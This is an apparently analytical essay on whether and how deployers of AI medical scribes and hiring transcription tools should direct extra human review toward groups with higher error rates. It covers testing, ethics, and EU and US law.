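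A test set should match the deployer's own use, since a scribe that handles sentences read aloud well may still fail in a noisy consultation. Ekstrom proposes testing scribes in stages, first measuring word errors by language, accent and dialect, then checking whether the scribe attributes words to the right speaker, and finally whether the note omits medical facts. This would show at which stage a disparity arises. A clinic with few patients from a group could record consultations with volunteers or actors from that group instead of waiting for enough visits.

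Vendors are much better placed than individual clinics to detect these disparities. A vendor with a thousand customers can build one test set for all of them, and may have enough traffic to detect a gap of half a percentage point. Ekstrom wants vendors to publish results by group as a routine condition of deployment, and *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* recommends regular reports on accents and speech impairments. A useful report would have to give the number of speakers, the kinds of error, the confidence intervals and the software version, and a buyer would need some way to verify it. A large buyer such as a health service could require this in its contracts, or keep a secret test set and run it on every new version.

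Independent audits would reduce the need for trust, and New York City has required them for automated hiring tools since 2023. But Holstege and colleagues note that auditors often struggle to access data and that organisations don't always have to publish the results.

Complaints need no test set and can reveal failures that nobody thought to look for, such as a scribe that drops the word "null" from a scan result. But they are a poor way to compare groups, even for a health service that knows how many notes each group has. In the earlier example, the service received only about two complaints from patients with long pauses, so chance could easily create or hide a difference. The comparison is also only fair if both groups are equally likely to notice an error and complain. A health service could instead treat each complaint as a lead and check a random sample of notes from patients with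 similar speech.

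## Whether extra review for some users is fair and lawful

A deployer that finds its AI makes more mistakes for some users could move reviewers' time towards them. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, this lowers the total number of errors from 174.8 to 110. Some people would still object because staff would pay more attention to one user than to another because of an accent or a diagnosis.

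### The case for checking everyone equally

The argument for uniform review assumes that a deployer should treat its users equally, and that checking everyone at the same rate does so. The second assumption is weaker. Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, a law review article on choosing between kinds of fairness, say that people who are alike in the relevant respects should get "similar treatment, and similar chances of errors". Uniform review can give people similar treatment without giving them similar chances of errors. In the clinic example, a doctor reads every note in the same way, but afterwards 2.4% of notes are wrong for patients with long pauses, compared with 0.8% for everyone else.

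Patients want a correct note and have little reason to care how long someone spent reviewing it, so the chance of error seems more important than the review time. The deployer shares responsibility for the errors that remain because it chose the software and decides where its reviewers spend their time. This is so even if, as a defender of uniform review can reply, the deployer controls its own effort but not the quality of the developer's software.

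Uniform review is also simple. Users can understand the rule, auditors can check it, and staff can't use it to favour anyone. The value of this simplicity depends on what the deployer gives up for it. Bambauer and Zarsky advise asking first whether to distinguish between people at all, and suggest a lottery or a queue when the differences between them are small or the measurements are too noisy. The Whisper recordings fit this description, because selecting speakers with aphasia would catch about one more error for every 330 segments reviewed. The deployer would give up much more in the two-group example, where concentrating review on group B catches one more error for every 15 reviews.

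Uniform review also doesn't require the deployer to classify anyone. Bambauer and Zarsky illustrate the trade-off with a court that must choose between three tools for predicting whether defendants are dangerous. The first is fairly accurate but overestimates the risk more often for Black and male defendants. The second errs equally for all groups, at a slightly higher rate. The third is as accurate as the first and errs equally for all groups, but it needs more sensitive personal data. A clinic that assigns extra review by diagnosis is like a court that picks the third tool, because its errors are fewer and more evenly spread but its patients give up some privacy. This loss of privacy is a good objection to sorting people by identity, but a deployer can also direct review in other ways.

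Finally, uniform review singles nobody out. The Dutch student finance agency, by contrast, concentrated its human checks on a minority, and the government later apologised for it. But the agency's staff were investigating the students, who could lose their grants. Someone who reviews an AI scribe's note is checking the software, and the patient usually benefits from a correction. Extra review is much easier to defend when it checks the AI on the user's behalf, and a deployer loses this defence if it uses the same queue to look for fraud.

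### What extra review costs everyone else

The case for risk-stratified review is that equal effort leaves people unequally protected, and that the same number of reviews can prevent more harm when allocated by risk. But in the two-group example, it leaves group A slightly worse off than uniform review does. The chance that an output is wrong rises by 0.08 percentage points in A, from 0.92% to 1%, and falls by 90 times as much in B, from 9.2% to 2%.

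People who didn't know which group they were in would have good reason to choose this policy, because it lowers their average risk from about 1.75% to 1.1%. This assumes an error does equal harm in both groups. If errors in A were ten times as harmful, the policy would prevent no more harm than uniform review, and users in A could reasonably object to it.

### A delayed note, a recorded stammer and a weak reviewer

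Extra review can harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose the clinic has a second person read the notes of patients with long pauses, and this delays each note by two days. If the second reader catches 80% of the errors that the doctor missed, the share of wrong notes falls from 2.4% to 0.48%. The clinic delays about 52 notes for each wrong note it prevents, and only patients with long pauses have to wait. That delay may be worthwhile for a routine check-up, but it probably isn't for an urgent referral.

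Uniform review avoids this unfairness, but the clinic can avoid it too, by moving these notes to the front of the queue or by releasing them at once with a warning that the second check is still to come. It can also hire more staff, so that the clinic pays for the extra review instead of the patient waiting longer. If none of this is possible, the clinic should count the delay as a burden of the review, since the earlier formulas included only staff time.

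In the second case, a job applicant who stammers records an interview, and the software's transcript is full of errors. A person could correct it, but then more strangers would hear the recording because the applicant stammers. Without the correction, the applicant may get a low score for answers they never gave. The applicant bears both the loss of privacy and the risk of an inaccurate transcript, which is a strong reason to let them decide whether a person reviews the recording.

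The employer can also reduce the downsides of the choice. Someone other than the recruiter who decides on the hire could correct the transcript, so the recruiter could read the answers without hearing the stammer. The applicant could correct it instead, and decide whether to include repeated sounds, which people who stammer disagree about. But this gives the applicant work that fluent applicants don't have, so the employer shouldn't make it the only option.

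The third case is a group for which the reviewers are less accurate than they are for other groups. If they only miss more errors, extra review still helps, though not as much. If they also change right answers into wrong ones and are less accurate than the AI overall, extra review adds errors, as shown earlier.

Bambauer and Zarsky cite evidence that human corrections can be biased. When child-protection workers departed from a risk score, they tended to move more Black families into the high-risk category. Judges who departed from risk scores were harsher on Black defendants and more lenient with young defendants. Judging families and defendants leaves more room for prejudice than correcting a transcript does, but the Philadelphia court reporters show that transcribers can also do worse for one group.

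A deployer whose reviewers are less accurate for group B should try to fix that before it uses the lower benefit of each review as a reason to review the group less and leave it unprotected. The deployer hired and trained these reviewers, and it could find people who know the dialect or ask a speech therapist to help. Until it does, more review by the same people is also the wrong remedy.

### Routing by identity, input or request

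A deployer can assign extra review based on the user's recorded group, a feature of the input such as a noisy recording or a low confidence score, or the user's own request.

| Basis for extra review | What it costs the user | Who may miss out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Disclosure of a diagnosis or background | People with no diagnosis or no label on file |
| Input | Little effort, but also little say | People for whom the AI is confidently wrong |
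| Request | Time, and the awkwardness of asking | People who don't know that an AI was involved |

Assigning extra review by identity still works when the AI's confidence scores fail for an entire group, but it treats everyone in the group alike. Error rates differed widely among the thirteen young British men in the study of conversational speech, and a rule based on their accents would have given them all the same review. The men with few errors would also have learned that the clinic expected them to be hard to understand.

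Basing review on features of the input requires no disclosure and allows review to increase gradually with the risk. Bambauer and Zarsky recommend gradual treatment over sharp cutoffs where possible, because where a cutoff falls can affect one group far more than another. In their example, a court could release low-risk defendants, set bail or electronic monitoring for those in the middle, and detain only those with the highest scores. A clinic could likewise add reading time as the risk rises.

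However, sorting by input isn't always neutral. A rule that flags long silences would select many patients with aphasia, even if no one entered a diagnosis. These patients would get extra review without knowing why, so they couldn't object to it or point out that the rule had flagged them by mistake.

Letting users request a check respects their wishes best, and they can take account of things the deployer doesn't know, such as how much an error would matter to them. But many people won't ask. In Healthwatch England's poll, nearly 90% of recent patients were not aware of any AI scribe. If 10% of the users in group B asked for a check, and the AI erred as often for them as for the rest of the group, B's error rate would fall from 10% to 9.2%. Uniform review of a tenth of all outputs would reduce it by the same amount.

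Bambauer and Zarsky also warn that rights to opt out of automated decisions or to appeal to a person can reduce accuracy and equality, because the person may be harsher or more biased than the software. Their warning is a good reason to check the outcomes of requests, but it only weakly supports refusing a patient who just wants someone to compare a note with a recording.

The three methods work best in combination. A clinic can use features of the input by default and ask every patient whether they want an extra check, without asking why. Patients should also be able to refuse it. The clinic then needs to use identity mainly for groups in which the other signals fail, and it can only identify those groups by testing.

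### Repairing or withdrawing the model

Another objection is that extra review lets a deployer keep using a faulty product. Reviewers' corrections hide the fault from users, and the developer has less reason to fix it. The affected users then depend on a safeguard that the deployer may cut when money is short.

Repairing a system can also remove far more errors than reviewing its output. In the experiment with sounds added to recordings, a good voice activity detector reduced Whisper's rate of detected inventions from 21.3% to 0.2%. A reviewer would have to catch 99% of the inventions to do as well. Further training halved one model's word error rate for new speakers with dysarthria. But such repairs are often up to the developer, and patients need correct notes in the meantime.

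Withdrawing the model is always possible, but whether it helps depends on what replaces it. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that purely human decisions are also biased and inaccurate. The fair comparison is between the reviewed AI output and the alternative for the same group. Suppose that when doctors write their own notes for patients whose speech has long pauses, 3% of the notes contain an error. If doctors reviewing the scribe's notes catch 80% of its errors, 2.4% of the reviewed notes are wrong and these patients are better off with the scribe. If they catch only 60%, 4.8% are wrong, and the clinic should stop using the scribe for these patients or find a better one.

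If the deployer withdraws the product for one group, those patients lose any benefit of having a doctor who types less. Withdrawing it for everyone would make the groups more equal but could leave most patients with worse notes. Extra review is therefore most defensible as a temporary measure, with a deadline for the developer to fix the fault and an error rate above which the deployer stops using the product for that group.

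### Which moral view supports which objective

Utilitarians want the least total harm and care who suffers it only if that changes the total. They would therefore give group B no reviews in the earlier version of the example, where the catch rate is 80% in group A and 5% in group B.

Prioritarians also want to reduce harm, but give more weight to harm to people who are already worse off. In this version, one review prevents an average of 0.008 errors in A and 0.005 in B, so a prioritarian would review B if an error there counted at least 1.6 times as much as one in A. John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off is stricter, and it resembles the objective of minimising the highest error rate. But Rawls applied it to the basic institutions of a society, so using it to divide a reviewer's time extends it beyond that use.

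Egalitarians object to the gap itself, which supports the objective of equal residual error. The standard reply is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making some people worse off to reduce it is an improvement in one respect, even when it benefits nobody. In the earlier example with 5,000 reviews and a catch rate of 90%, strict equality leaves group A with 36 avoidable errors. The second of the court's three tools is open to the same objection if its higher error rate makes it worse for every group.

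Most egalitarians can accept this objection by treating equality as one value among several. Some may add that a shared problem is more likely to be solved, because the larger group will also demand better software. But the deployer would find this hard to justify to the people in group A whose errors it chose to ignore, especially when it could put pressure on the developer through its contract.

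All three objectives recommend giving every review to B in the original example, so a deployer often doesn't need to settle the philosophical question. It does need to decide which errors count, because a group can be worse off by one measure and better off by another. Among the defendants in a well-known study of the COMPAS risk score, Black people who didn't reoffend would have been detained almost twice as often as white people who didn't. White people who did reoffend would have been released more often than Black people who did. The first error harms the defendant and the second harms future victims. Bambauer and Zarsky note that most violent crime is between people of the same race, so the scores arguably protected potential Black victims better than potential white victims.

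In general, no system can have equal rates of every kind of error in every group. Bambauer and Zarsky conclude that, where the law sets no priority, a trade-off that someone has thought through and documented should count as fair enough. This standard is reasonable if the deployer has measured its errors by group, but without those measurements it would only be guessing at the trade-off it documents.

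### Oversight duties in the European Union

None of the main EU or US rules requires a deployer to review outputs in proportion to each group's error rate. The closest EU rules are the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, with measures that fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Article 26 will require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the system performs.

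Article 13 also requires the developer's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups. If the instructions show that the system makes more errors for people who stammer, an employer will find it harder to argue that the same brief check for everyone is enough. But the Act sets no minimum amount of review for any group.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification. The first date applies to employment and the second to medical devices, according to the National Law Review. The duties may never apply to a scribe that isn't a medical device, or to one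 that is but needs no outside certification.

Some systems will also remain exempt after the deadlines. A developer that lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A private employer could therefore use a hiring tool released in 2026 for years without these oversight duties.

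Even when the duties apply, they may do little for fairness. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify three hopes for human oversight, which are that people will correct bias and errors, that someone will be accountable, and that people will bring empathy to decisions. They argue that the Act is meant to counter discrimination, since the purpose of oversight includes protecting fundamental rights, but that it only partly supports these hopes. The gaps they list include a lack of rules on oversight by the organisation as a whole and on how long oversight should last. Without rules on duration, a deployer could continue extra review indefinitely instead of replacing a faulty product.

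Two other duties already apply. Deployers must take measures to help their staff understand AI, taking into account the groups on whom they use it, though the July regulation clarifies that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in many decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. An applicant whom software rejects before any recruiter sees the recording could rely on this right, but it helps only those who know about it and ask for a review.

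### Accommodation and discrimination in the United States

US law treats extra review for a disability differently from extra review for race or national origin. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for an applicant's known disability unless this would cause undue hardship. It also requires them to give tests in a way that measures the intended skill and not an applicant's impaired speech, unless speech is the skill being tested. A corrected transcript or a live interview could be such an accommodation for an applicant who stammers.

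The ADA also favours review by request. Before making a job offer, an employer generally may not ask whether an applicant has a disability, but it may ask whether they need an accommodation for the interview, and the applicant may decline one. Applicants without a disability can't use the ADA to complain that someone else received extra help. But the duty to accommodate concerns one person's needs, so an employer can meet it without comparing error rates between groups.

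Race and national origin are different because federal law forbids treating people worse on these grounds, whichever group they belong to. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that a company that deliberately includes a protected trait in its system takes a significant legal risk, even if the aim is to make the system fairer. If a deployer gave extra review to everyone of a certain national origin, people who didn't get it could bring a claim. Sending cases to review based on poor audio or low confidence is probably safer, since the same test applies to everyone, but a deployer that chose the test as a stand-in for ethnicity could still face a claim.

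Legal pressure to correct racial disparities has weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability (liability for unequal effects without intent to discriminate) from its Title VI regulations. The US health department, HHS, did the same on 23 July 2026. The head of its civil rights office said it would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

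HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. A hospital that knew its scribe made more errors for patients with a certain accent, and did nothing, might still have to explain itself, but the gap alone no longer makes it liable under these regulations. In employment, the statute itself imposes disparate-impact liability, so an agency can't remove it by changing its rules.

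### The health rule on decision tools

The federal rule closest to this subject is § 92.210 of the health non-discrimination regulations, published in the Federal Register (2024). It bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support patient care decisions. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises it as a duty to take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when using AI.

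That duty covers only tools whose input variables measure one of these traits. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find such tools and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A risk score that uses a patient's age clearly qualifies. A speech recogniser that does badly on an accent has no variable for national origin, so it probably falls outside this part of the rule. The general ban on discrimination could still apply, but only if a scribe counts as a tool that supports clinical decisions, which is debatable.

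Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions of the regulations to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. In June, HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the regulations remain in effect.

The disability provisions of the same regulations may be more useful to a patient with aphasia. They require effective communication and reasonable modifications, so the patient could ask the clinic to check each note against the recording or to stop using the scribe. Separate disability regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act are also in dispute. According to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026), a settlement proposed in August would remove only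 the provisions on living in the community.
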